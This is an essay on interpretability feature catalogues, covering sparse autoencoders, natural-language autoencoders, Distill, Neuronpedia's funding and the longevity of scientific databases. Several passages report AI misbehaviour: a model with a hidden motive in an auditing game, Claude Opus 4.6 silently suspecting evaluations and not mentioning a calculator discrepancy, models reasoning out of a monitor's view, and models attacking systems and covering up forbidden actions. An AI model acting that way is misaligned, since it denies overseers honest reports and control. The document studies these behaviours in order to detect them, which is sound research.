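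Unreliable latents also do less harm in discovery. If a latent for headlines about protests missed half of them, it would be useless as a detector, but its label could still suggest that such headlines get more readers. Researchers could then test that idea by marking all the protest headlines some other way.

The persona and butterfly studies fit this argument well. In both, the researchers started from a difference between two groups and used the dictionary to find out what the difference consisted of. In the persona studies, they also steered models successfully, but they did this to test the latents they had found. Vetter and colleagues used random latents as their control, which are much easier to beat than a well-chosen prompt.

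The auditing game doesn't fit well with the argument that SAEs suit tasks where the concept is unknown. The hidden motive was an unknown concept, but the SAE didn't help. A dictionary can only reveal concepts that it has latents for, so the argument also has to assume that the dictionary's training text contains enough about whatever somebody will later want to discover.

SAEs have also done well at detection in one case. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used them to detect images unlike those an image classifier was trained on. Their method compares the latents active on an image with the average for the class that the classifier chose, and flags the image if the match is poor. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the method correctly ranks a random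 ordinary image against a random unusual one. Averaged over eight collections of unusual images, the AUROC for a vision transformer was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. For an older type of network, the lead was only 89.6% to 89.3%.

This isn't a clear counterexample, because the method tests only whether the overall pattern of latents is unusual and doesn't search for any named concept. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts, and cite some promising results. Their distinction is a reasonable guide to where to try a dictionary first, but it doesn't predict every result.

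### Describing activations in words

The auditing agents did better with natural language autoencoders, which have no list of concepts to choose from. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation vector h into a short text z, and the second has to work out the vector from the text alone. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

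‖h − r(z)‖²

where r(z) is the second model's reconstruction. For three Claude models, the finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The text is readable mainly because both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude. In an early experiment without this step, some texts turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

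With such an autoencoder, agents could win the auditing game without seeing any of the model's training data. For example, they got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on the same kind of general text as the SAE, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained what that model had learned from the synthetic documents. The layer also mattered, as descriptions from autoencoders for a later layer included individual habits but not reward models.

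Researchers have also used the descriptions to explain behaviour in a model meant for release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This finding is convincing because the evidence for it doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

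Other claims are harder to confirm. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of its responses showed signs of suspicion, and on 7 of those 10 it never mentioned this in its output. Nobody can observe what the model really believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the test questions more realistic.

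The details that the autoencoders make up are usually related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one autoencoder output the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens.

Compute is another limitation. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Describing each activation vector then takes about 500 tokens, so describing one vector for every token of a 10,000-token text would take five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer texts impractical, whereas an SAE needs so little compute that it might run on every token.

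The Jacobian lens reads activations without a dictionary and takes less compute than methods that use one. It lists words that a layer seems to represent. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, that detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which published the Golden Gate Bridge latent, changed its priorities in 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of detail.

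One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it did this, and they can't wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

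The results so far were another reason for the change. Researchers had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while turning activations into text was working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors that used it. Lindsey writes that concern about reasoning that models don't write out makes it more urgent to improve, test and use tools that inspect activations directly.

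This decision counts against the hope that a big enough dictionary would soon explain a whole model, since the team with perhaps the most experience building them now puts other work first. It doesn't show that the latents in older dictionaries were wrong or useless, because it was about how one company should spend its time under pressure. The team had still been working on a new type of SAE in June 2026, when Anthropic reported on "turn-averaged" SAEs.

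### What a fixed catalogue still offers

Because a catalogue is a fixed list of latents, researchers can return to its entries. They can count how many latents change after fine-tuning, or test whether another group's latent does what its label suggests, and Vetter and colleagues' study depended on both. A natural language autoencoder generates its text partly at random, so two descriptions of the same activation vector can differ, and neither has an identifier that researchers could cite.

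Latents are also useful for checking what the newer tools suggest. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The natural language descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem. A latent is a simple calculation on one activation vector, so it leaves less room for invention than a language model's description does.

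Browsing a catalogue can also be useful, and researchers discovered high-low frequency detectors this way. But the auditing game shows that it is risky to conclude that something isn't in the model because it didn't turn up in a search of a catalogue.

A catalogue of neurons would at least include every unit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that such a catalogue may be enough. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but he now thinks that he and other researchers misread such examples as evidence of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. With later improvements in network design, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them are. He calls his view a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. If he is right, much of the work of training dictionaries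 was unnecessary, but researchers would still need the pages, labels and tests they developed for latents to catalogue neurons.

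## Publishing a catalogue as an interactive article

A catalogue of neurons or latents is too big to print. At ten entries per page, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would fill 3.4 million pages. A paper can show only a few entries, which its authors choose. Templeton and colleagues warned that the four latents they examined first were not representative of the rest.

Even claims about a single entry are hard to check on paper. Latent 1M/1013764 in the smallest dictionary seems to respond to errors in code. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activity on a correct program, Claude made up an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the bug.

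These tests are good evidence for the cases shown. But Templeton and colleagues also looked through the latent's other examples and found many kinds of error, such as array overflows and false claims like 1 == 2. A reader with only a printed paper sees a few of these examples and can't tell how many of the others are unrelated to errors.

### Letting readers choose the example

An interactive article can show readers material that its text leaves out. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and his co-workers admit that they cherry-picked the cells they used to compare "fireboat" with "streetcar". They then provide a diagram that lets readers choose from many other ImageNet classes and several layers, and see which cells contribute to each class. The diagram also shows the cells that count against a class, which the text doesn't discuss.

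A reader who doubts that water helps the network tell boats from land vehicles could pick another kind of boat and see whether the water cells support it, then do the same for a truck. If the water cells supported the truck just as strongly, the explanation would look much weaker.

The diagram uses the same synthetic pictures and the same linear approximation for every class, so it can show whether an example is typical but not whether the method is sound. To help readers check the method, the article links to notebooks, documents with code that they can run and change.

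### How Distill worked

The atlas article appeared in Distill, an online machine-learning journal that Chris Olah and Shan Carter founded while working at Google Brain. Nielsen (2017) announced the launch on 20 March 2017 in a post titled *Distill*, and hoped that readers would eventually change models and test hypotheses inside an article. Distill registered with the usual scholarly indexes so that its authors would get academic credit.

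A central aim of Distill was to get researchers credit for interactive articles and visualizations. Its founders thought that researchers made few of them because institutions didn't count them as real publications, and that a peer-reviewed journal could change this. Distill also accepted resources such as datasets and tools as a separate type of article, so a catalogue could have qualified without a new research finding, although every article had to advance discussion in the field.

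Authors submitted an article as a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An editor first decided whether it suited the journal, then brought in outside reviewers, who judged how well it communicated, whether its general claims matched its results, and whether the authors were open about weaknesses. When Distill published an article, it made the repository public, so anyone could read the reviews.

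Readers could also report problems after publication, and Distill could show serious ones in the margin if the authors didn't deal with them. This would suit a catalogue well, because people find some mistakes only when they start looking up entries.

By August 2018 the journal Distill had published 12 papers and had more than a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each. Distill (2018) calculated that this would put it in the top 2% of journals, but conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair because it published so little. The journal had received 59 submissions for a prize but had not yet awarded it, partly because the editors had no good way to evaluate lecture series that lasted many hours. A catalogue with thousands of entries would be similarly hard to review.

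### Why the editors stopped

Distill told authors to expect to spend 100 hours or more on an interactive article. Its editors, who were volunteers with other jobs, could spend another 20 to 80 hours helping. The editors dropped their mentoring policy in 2018, but each article still needed a lot of time from them. On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite.

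Several volunteers had burned out, and the editors blamed this partly on conflicting roles. An editor might spend weeks improving an article and then have to reject it. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which they couldn't accept and still judge the article independently.

Distill's editors also wrote many of its articles, including the one on the atlas, which both founders co-wrote. Some critics saw this as self-promotion, even though an independent editor handled such submissions. Distill therefore held back several of its editors' articles that it considered valuable.

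The editors also no longer believed a journal was necessary. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even when a journal published it. They now thought the main obstacles were the amount of work involved and the need for a rare combination of scientific and design skills. They recommended that authors publish most articles on their own websites.

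They gave no supporting figures, for example on how hiring committees had treated Distill papers. But they had spent years acting on the opposite theory, so their change of mind deserves some weight.

### Do interactive articles improve understanding?

In *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, one of Distill's later articles, Hohman, Conlen and colleagues (2020) reviewed the case for the format. They examined more than sixty interactive articles and connected their techniques with research on education, journalism and visualization. This research shows, for example, that people learn better from words and pictures together than from either alone, and better when the material comes in short segments.

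This evidence mostly supports particular techniques, some of which also work in a printed book. Little research has tested whether whole interactive articles work better than static ones. Hohman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that laboratory results may not apply to ordinary reading. Hohman, who also launched an interactive magazine, told Storybench that the techniques give a "moderate boost" to how much people remember. In *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen also notes a lack of evidence about how people use such articles in practice.

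Many readers don't use the interactive parts of an article. Hohman and colleagues cite a report from *The New York Times* that only a fraction of its readers used them, and that designers should move away from interactivity. About 3% of people who viewed Distill articles with notebooks opened a notebook.

That is a low figure for a teaching tool, but it is still more than 6,000 people, and one reader who finds a mistake can tell everyone else, as Chen did with Neuronpedia's scoring tests. The case for making a catalogue interactive therefore depends more on letting readers check it than on helping them learn. Beyond the small SAEfarer pilot, there is hardly any evidence about how well readers learn from interactive feature catalogues.

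### A laboratory's own journal

Anthropic's interpretability team, which Olah had joined, published its research on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which lists its first paper under December 2021. The team explains there that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill, and gives the atlas article as a striking example of what interactive articles can do for interpretability. The team later published the toy models of superposition and both of Anthropic's large studies of latents there.

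Because the team has its own site, it can share results that would never become papers. In June 2026 Anthropic asked readers to treat that month's updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Olah's estimate of over a billion features and the tests of latents' sensitivity both came from such updates. Researchers who cite these updates should say that the results are preliminary.

The main drawback of publishing on a laboratory's own site is the loss of independence. The laboratory decides what to publish and how much of a catalogue to show, whereas Distill appointed an outside editor when its own editors submitted work, and it published the reviews. Distill's editors also worried that outside collaborators might feel less comfortable publishing on another organization's site.

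Feature browsers such as Neuronpedia solve part of this problem by hosting a paper's catalogue separately from the paper, so readers can look up entries that the authors didn't choose.

### The Claude study as a PDF

In May 2026 Anthropic posted its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet on arXiv, the main server for machine-learning preprints. It doesn't appear to have explained why. One likely reason is that researchers look for papers there and can miss work published only on a laboratory's website.

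A comment by Hoagy, a former member of the team, gives this guess some support. Hoagy had recommended the Transformer Circuits Thread and Distill as sources of work that was missing from arXiv or available there only in limited form. After learning that some of the papers were on arXiv, Hoagy said the reason for missing them was that those versions had almost no citations, and added that the web pages contained many extra results. If that explanation is right, a paper can be posted as a PDF and still go unnoticed.

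The PDF has one advantage over the web version, an abstract, in which Templeton and colleagues state that they have no rigorous way to evaluate whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. Much of the rest is nearly identical, including instructions that make little sense on paper. Templeton and colleagues still tell readers to click on a latent's number to see more examples, and "highly recommend" exploring their interactive map.

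Without the interactive map, readers have only the three neighbourhoods that the authors chose. The one around an immunology latent has separate groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with legal and social immunity well away from the rest. The one around a latent for inner conflict has themes but no clear groups. Three examples are too few to show which pattern is more common, but the map lets readers look at many more.

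The first page of the PDF refers readers to the web version, so for now they can find the missing material. Distill would probably have disliked this arrangement. It was wary of articles that had also appeared informally elsewhere, because it didn't want people to treat its version as a blog post accompanying the real paper.

### Credit without a hypothesis

Other sciences have a simpler way to give credit for a resource, the data paper. Its authors describe how they collected a dataset, what it contains and how others can use it. Reviewers judge the quality of the data and documentation, and the authors don't need to test a hypothesis. The biology journal *Nucleic Acids Research* devotes an issue to databases every year. Teams can describe a new database there or report changes to an existing one, so maintaining a database can lead to further publications.

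Machine learning has similar venues. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* began as a way to make papers free on the early web, as Schölkopf (2021) recalls in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*. It now has a sister journal for data called DMLR.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't fit these categories perfectly, since it is a trained network rather than a dataset or benchmark. But the texts, activations and labels on its feature pages are data, and a team could submit them with the weights. Distill's experience is a reason for modest expectations, because an institution that ignores unusual publications may also ignore data papers, even though data papers have an ordinary format and people can cite them like any other paper.

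The documentation in a data paper might be more useful than the credit it brings. A good data paper on a catalogue would specify the exact model, the training text, the random seed and how to run the weights. It would also report how many latents are dead and how many labels anyone has tested. A reviewer who asked for these details would have objected to the nearly empty README for Llama Scope R1.

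Reviewers can't read millions of entries, but they could check a random sample. If a reviewer tested 100 randomly chosen labels and 20 failed, the failure rate for the whole catalogue would probably be between 12% and 28%:

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.08

The uncertainty depends almost entirely on the sample size, so 100 labels would be about as informative for a dictionary of 34 million latents as for one of 16,000. The reviewer would have to draw the sample, because authors who chose the entries could make almost any catalogue look good.

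## Funding, maintenance and closure

A team that publishes a catalogue takes on running costs. Somebody has to store the files, run the servers, update the software and correct mistakes for as long as people rely on the entries.

### What a catalogue costs after release

Storage is a small part of the cost of maintaining a catalogue. Neuronpedia's five terabytes of data cost about $100 a month at two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage. Keeping all 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind stored while making Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month at the same price, so it makes sense to publish the trained weights without the activations.

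Running live models costs more than storing pages. Visitors can test text or steer a model only while a server has that model loaded. A graphics processor rented at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. Someone also has to maintain the servers. In a comment on his post *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, Lin (2024) said that while he slept, an anonymous user had run many searches at once, which triggered a bug and crashed Neuronpedia's model server.

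A catalogue can fail in several ways, and money prevents only some of them. Its site can close, or it can move and leave dead links in papers. Its software can stop working on current computers. Researchers can also lose interest in the model it describes, even if the catalogue still works.

### What became of Microscope, Lucid and the neuron viewer

When OpenAI opened Microscope in 2020, it planned to add more networks and techniques within months. It doesn't appear to have announced a closure since. Ecosyste.ms lists the code for Lucid, the software that made Microscope's pictures, as archived, so people can copy it but can no longer report problems or propose fixes. The last change dates from February 2023, and 85 reported issues remain open.

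Lucid had already fallen behind Google's TensorFlow, the software it runs on. It doesn't support TensorFlow 2, as Sparkier notes in *Luna*, a replacement library. According to Lucid's SourceForge page, its volunteer maintainers had warned users not to expect much technical support. Existing pictures are unaffected, but anyone making new ones with Lucid has to set up old software first.

In 2023, OpenAI published a viewer for GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons. Users complained about missing data. One found that the code fetched its neuron records from a Microsoft server and didn't show how OpenAI had extracted them. The user also reported that the demonstration notebooks didn't work and that several problems had gone unanswered for months. It is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains the viewer. Neuronpedia built its first pages from OpenAI's data, so at least some of the records exist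 elsewhere.

Other people have rebuilt parts of Microscope. Devkar's *Inception V1 Microscope* (2026) covers 5,804 neurons. Each page has a synthetic image, the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most, and crops of the regions responsible. Shin's *Feature Visualization* has a playground with more than 1,500 units from the same network. These rebuilds don't prove that the original has gone. A paper that cites Microscope's page for neuron 4c:447 still links to OpenAI's address, and the rebuilds can't repair that link if it breaks.

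Rebuilt catalogues can also break. *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* describes a collection with up to 100 images for each of 2,560 neurons in one of OpenAI's image networks. The full preview on Hugging Face has crashed, and the instructions for loading images still contain the placeholder "your-username" where the owner's name should be.

Some older and simpler pages have lasted better. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 Distill article by Olah and colleagues, shows InceptionV1's units layer by layer and was still available in 2026, five years after Distill stopped publishing. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, also hosts plain lists of units with labels such as "sky" and "veined". Pages like these need a web host but no model server. These two examples are weak evidence that simple pages generally last, since nobody has counted the ones that disappeared.

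### When the format no longer fits

Neuroscope, the database that supplied some of Neuronpedia's first examples, has a different problem. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, note that nobody has kept it up to date with newer models. Adding those models would also require a new kind of page, because many of them have gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two numbers from its input, g and u, and multiplies them like this:

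activation = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^−g)

Swish(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and slightly below zero when g is negative. The activation is therefore positive whenever g and u have the same sign. It is about 7.9 when g is 4 and u is 2, but only about 0.5 when g is −1 and u is −2. A page that lists the strongest positive activations would probably show only cases where g and u are both positive.

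Such a page would omit the clearest pattern for one neuron in the language model OLMo 7B. Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in what activates the neuron when g and u are both positive. When both are negative, which happens 17% of the time, the strongest activations occur where "again" is a likely next word, as after "once". Their site, GLUScope, therefore shows separate examples for each of the four combinations of signs.

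GLUScope also costs little to keep online. Its website has pages for only a few neurons, but a dataset on Hugging Face holds the statistics and strongest examples for every neuron in the model. A reader who wants another page can generate it from the dataset without running the model on all the text again, then submit it to the public site.

### Who pays for Neuronpedia

At first, Lin paid for Neuronpedia's hosting and model servers himself. In early 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI safety, funded the project for a year. When Lin released the code in March 2025, he also thanked two other funders, AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as well as OpenAI's Superalignment team.

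The project also takes donations. Neuronpedia's *Decode*, a fundraising page, names Ashgro as the organisation that hosts the project and lists one donor, David Chanin, who trained the Gemma 4 dictionaries on the site. Larger donors may well give by other routes. Neuronpedia doesn't appear to publish a budget, so outsiders can't tell how long it could continue without a new grant. Its later partners include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A collaboration can help pay for hosting, but it can also increase the cost.

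If Neuronpedia closed, another group could use its open code and its exports of activations, labels and metadata to rebuild most feature pages without rerunning the models. But the exports are kept in Neuronpedia's own online storage, so somebody would have to copy them before Neuronpedia stopped paying for the storage. Links in papers would break unless the owner of the web address redirected them.

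The live functions would be harder to save, because a new host would need its own model servers. Searching the labels also requires an OpenAI API key, according to the instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, so a rescued copy would depend on OpenAI. The new host would also need people who understood the code. When Lin released the code, he said the biggest risk was that poor documentation or structure would stop others from using it.

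### How long biological databases last

Feature catalogues are too new for a study of how long they last, but biological databases have been closing for decades. *Longevity of Biological Databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015) followed 326 of them for 18 years. More than 60% went offline in that time, and another 14% stayed online without updates. Most of the surviving databases had core support from an institution whose main work depended on them.

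Friedrichs and Königs (2023) found a much better result in *A web-based platform for the annotation and analysis of NAR-published databases*. Of the 2,025 databases they checked from the journal *Nucleic Acids Research*, about 75% were online. Both results can be right, because the later study included many younger databases. If 5% of databases died each year, 60% would be gone after 18 years but only 25% after about five and a half. The later study also counted a database as available even if nobody had updated it recently.

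It is hard to check automatically whether a database is still online. Friedrichs and Königs point out that when a dead database's address redirects to another site, a program may still receive the status code for a working page. Sometimes an unrelated or malicious site takes over the address. They therefore checked entries by hand and aimed to recheck each one at least once a year.

A smaller survey, *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions*, found that 26 of 79 databases had no working website or download. Some had become redundant, but in many cases the information was gone. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* describes "zombie databases", which stay online although nobody maintains them. Their names and links gradually go out of date, and they can mislead people.

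The worst survival figures come from palaeontology. Dowding, Dunne and colleagues (2026), in *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology’s digital databases*, studied 118 databases that researchers ran without a government body. Nearly half became inactive within five years, and fewer than 15% lasted a decade. The share that lasted less than 15 years is uncertain, because it is about 85% in the abstract but the main text implies about 95%. Databases counted as inactive when their updates and publications had stopped, so some may still be readable.

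Dowding and colleagues note that five years is also the length of many large research grants. This suggests that databases often close when their first grant ends, although the survey didn't establish why each one closed. Neuronpedia's first grant lasted a year.

### When a grant ends

In 2025 the US government cancelled the main grant for FlyBase, a database of fruit fly genes and genomes, along with other grants at Harvard University. The National Human Genome Research Institute had supported FlyBase through Harvard since 1992. About 4,000 laboratories use the database, and the grant was worth $2 million a year, according to PLOS.

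The FlyBase team had prepared for trouble by collecting voluntary user fees. But it had reported the fees as income on the grant that was terminated, so it lost access to them too, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*. The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year but future remains in flux* reports that layoffs followed. By October, FlyBase had raised enough from foundations, scientific societies and individual researchers to run for another year (FlyBase, 2025).

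FlyBase (2026) announced in March that the institute had restored funding for the American teams but not for the essential curation team in Cambridge, England. Cambridge now asks laboratories to contribute $250 a year to FlyBase for each fly researcher. Replacing the whole $2 million this way would take contributions for 8,000 researchers, or two in each of the 4,000 laboratories. Cambridge needs only part of that sum, but laboratories can easily put off voluntary payments.

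The FlyBase team warns that without the money, the database will freeze in its current state and gradually become less useful. Freezing would matter less for a catalogue of latents, because the trained network it describes never changes, whereas biologists keep publishing findings about fly genes that curators have to add. An old feature page can have a bad label, but its examples remain correct for that model and dictionary.

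The plant database TAIR covers thale cress, a small weed that many geneticists study. It began charging for subscriptions after the US National Science Foundation phased out its grant in the early 2010s. Universities and companies must pay for full access, and the data become free after a year. TAIR's income therefore doesn't depend on one funder. Subscriptions would probably be harder for a feature catalogue, because it has fewer readers and a paywall would stop outsiders from checking claims about latents.

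Funders can also share the responsibility. The Global Biodata Coalition is a group of organisations that fund biological research, and it keeps a list of the databases whose loss would do the most damage. Interpretability has no equivalent list. It would be short, and Neuronpedia, the main dictionary suites and the libraries that run them would make up most of it.

### Ways to keep a catalogue

| Method | What it preserves | Main weakness |
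|---|---|---|
| Deposit in a research archive | Weights, texts, activations and labels | No search or live tests |
| Static snapshot | Readable pages | Readers can't try their own text |
| Mirror at another institution | Whatever the mirror copies | Needs staff and can fall behind |
| Merger with a larger database | Entries and some upkeep | Requires a common format |
| Subscriptions | Staff and corrections | Limits access |
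| Endowment | A steady income | Needs a large sum at the start |
| Planned retirement | Time to make copies | Live functions end |

A cyberattack on Berlin's natural history museum cut off access to a database of marine plankton fossils, which had depended on one expert and intermittent grants. Dowding and colleagues report that versions saved on Zenodo, a public research archive, are helping with its recovery. A static snapshot preserves only what it captured, though, and an automatic web archive may miss examples that a feature page loads after a reader clicks.

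Mergers have worked well in palaeontology, where the database Neotoma is absorbing 34 smaller ones. Costello and co-authors (2014) conclude that larger biodiversity databases attract more users, contributors and funding, and that partnerships run most of the successful ones. FlyBase plans to finish joining the Alliance of Genome Resources by 2028. The Alliance combines databases on several laboratory species. Hosting a dictionary on Neuronpedia is a similar step, but it means more damage if Neuronpedia fails.

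If an endowment paid out 4% a year, it would take $50 million to replace FlyBase's $2 million grant. Storing Neuronpedia's five terabytes at the price above would take about $30,000. A university or foundation could therefore guarantee that the files are kept for a small sum, even if nobody could promise to keep the servers and staff.

### When to let a catalogue lapse

Neuronpedia's founders expected some of its tools to be useful only briefly, and were content to drop them once researchers had answered the relevant question. A whole catalogue can also be useful only briefly, because companies replace their models quickly. Money spent on live servers for a model that nobody studies could instead pay for a dictionary of a new model. But a model's age alone is a poor guide to whether its catalogue is still useful, since researchers still use GPT-2.

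A better test is how hard the catalogue would be to replace. Dowding and colleagues estimate that collecting the contents of three fossil databases again would cost more than $3.6 billion, and some of the original sites no longer exist. For an open model, a program can remake a dictionary's feature pages in hours if somebody has kept the model, the dictionary, the text and working software. Retraining the dictionaries takes much more computing, especially for a suite as large as Gemma Scope.

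This suggests closing the live servers first and keeping the weights longest. Pages that papers cite should also stay readable, so people can check the claims. Private models are an exception because outsiders can't remake their pages. The pages for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, are worth keeping even if Anthropic never uses the model again.

Closing a catalogue well takes time and money too. The US National Science Foundation now offers some geoscience databases up to ten years of main support, followed by three years for winding down. A feature catalogue could need much less, perhaps a few months for its owners to announce a closing date, deposit the files in an archive and redirect the old addresses to static pages. Those pages should show when updates stopped and which labels people have found to be wrong.

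## Can a catalogue be a scientific result?

It would be easier to decide which catalogues deserve money and upkeep if people agreed on what a catalogue contributes to science. There are four main views:

- A catalogue is a result because it establishes what exists.
- A catalogue is an instrument, and its worth lies in what people later discover with it.
- A catalogue is a result only if its categories are real.
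- A catalogue is a description that people can mistake for understanding.

### Experiments without a theory

Philosophers of science long thought of experiments mainly as tests of theories. If experiments only test theories, making a catalogue is at best preparation for science. Steinle's *Entering New Fields* (1997) used historical cases to describe another kind, exploratory experimentation, which researchers typically do when they have no theory of a subject, or even no suitable concepts.

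Steinle's main example is the research that began in July 1820, when Ørsted discovered that electricity and magnetism affect each other. According to *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), other researchers could easily repeat the experiment, which needed only a battery, a wire and a compass needle. But the results didn't seem to fit the usual ideas of attraction and repulsion, and describing a single arrangement could take half a page. By the end of 1821, Ampère and Faraday had each developed new concepts for these effects, but the two sets were incompatible.

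Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four features of exploratory experimentation in Steinle's work. Researchers vary the conditions systematically and look for regularities of the form "if this, then that". They often need new concepts to state these regularities, and they try to reduce the experiment to the conditions the effect requires.

Work on dictionaries has some of these traits. Researchers vary the width, sparsity, training text and seed, and record what changes. The concepts of feature splitting and absorption came from such comparisons. Haueis (2022) argues in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience* that making new tools and forming new concepts often go together in neuroscience too.

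Exploration can also produce findings that last. *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* (Burian, 2022) describes how the biologist Jean Brachet spent decades mapping where DNA and RNA occur in embryos and cells. When he began in 1927, the accepted view was that RNA occurred in plants and DNA in animals. He had no theory that predicted where he would find either. By 1952 he had strong evidence that DNA is in the nucleus, that most RNA is outside it, and that cells need a lot of RNA to make a lot of protein. These findings became crucial for research on how cells make proteins.

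Olah and colleagues made a similar case for interpretability in *Zoom In*. They proposed treating a network somewhat as biologists treat an organism, by making claims about it that evidence could refute. They pointed out that the discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result.

Their best example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. Synthetic images, photographs and drawn curves all suggested that these neurons respond to curves at particular angles. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. The weights leading into the neurons implemented a recognisable method for detecting curves, and later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the handmade neurons behaved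 much like the originals.

This is convincing evidence that InceptionV1 has curve detectors. It supports the view that a catalogue can establish which features exist, but only for entries with this kind of evidence. A page with twenty examples and an automatic label is much weaker evidence, and adding a million similar pages doesn't strengthen the evidence for any one of them.

### The stamp-collecting objection

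A remark often attributed to the physicist Ernest Rutherford divides all science into physics and stamp collecting. As an objection to catalogues, it could run like this:

1. A catalogue only records and sorts particular things.
2. Recording and sorting things doesn't test a theory or explain anything.
3. Work produces a scientific result only if it tests a theory or explains something.
4. Therefore, a catalogue is not a scientific result.

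Brachet's work is a counterexample to the third premise. Finding where DNA is located was a result, even though it didn't test a theory or explain how cells use DNA.

The second premise is also doubtful, because a survey can provide evidence about a theory that nobody designed it to test. *Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) compares two ways of finding yeast genes whose activity rises and falls as a cell prepares to divide. Biologists measuring one gene at a time found about 100 such genes in two decades. Spellman and colleagues then used microarrays, which measure nearly all of a cell's genes at once, and published a catalogue of about 800 in 1998. The catalogue was evidence against one earlier team's belief that only a small number of genes behaved this way.

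The objection does apply to some collections. Franklin repeats a story that the physicist George Darwin recommended an occasional crazy experiment, such as playing a trumpet to the tulips every morning. A year of notes on those tulips would probably be worthless. The yeast survey was different because biologists already had good reasons to think that gene activity matters when cells divide. Franklin calls this background theory and distinguishes it from local theory about particular genes, which the survey didn't need.

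A catalogue of latents depends on the theory that networks store features as directions and that sparse dictionaries can find them. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, this theory is doubtful, and the catalogue may describe the wrong thing. A catalogue of neurons would depend less on the theory.

### Data that travel

Spellman's team collected about 400,000 measurements, far more than it could analyse, and put them on a website. Other laboratories then used them to answer questions the team had never thought of. People who see a catalogue as an instrument value it for later work like this.

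The philosopher Sabina Leonelli (2015) argues in *What Counts as Scientific Data?* that nothing is data in itself. A photograph, a blood sample or a colony of mice becomes data when somebody treats it as possible evidence for a claim and can pass it on to others. The same data can be reused to support different claims, including some about things the collectors weren't studying.

The route data take from their producers to their users is sometimes called a data journey. Every stage takes work, because somebody has to choose a format, describe how the data arose and store them where others can find them. These choices affect what later users can learn. For example, Neuronpedia stored individual answers from its scoring tests, so Chen could use them as evidence about the tests as well as about the labels.

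Many interpretability researchers also judge their work by its uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists goals such as monitoring AI systems for dangerous behaviour, changing how they work and predicting what they will do in new situations, and concludes that the field is still far from most of them. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since given such goals more weight.

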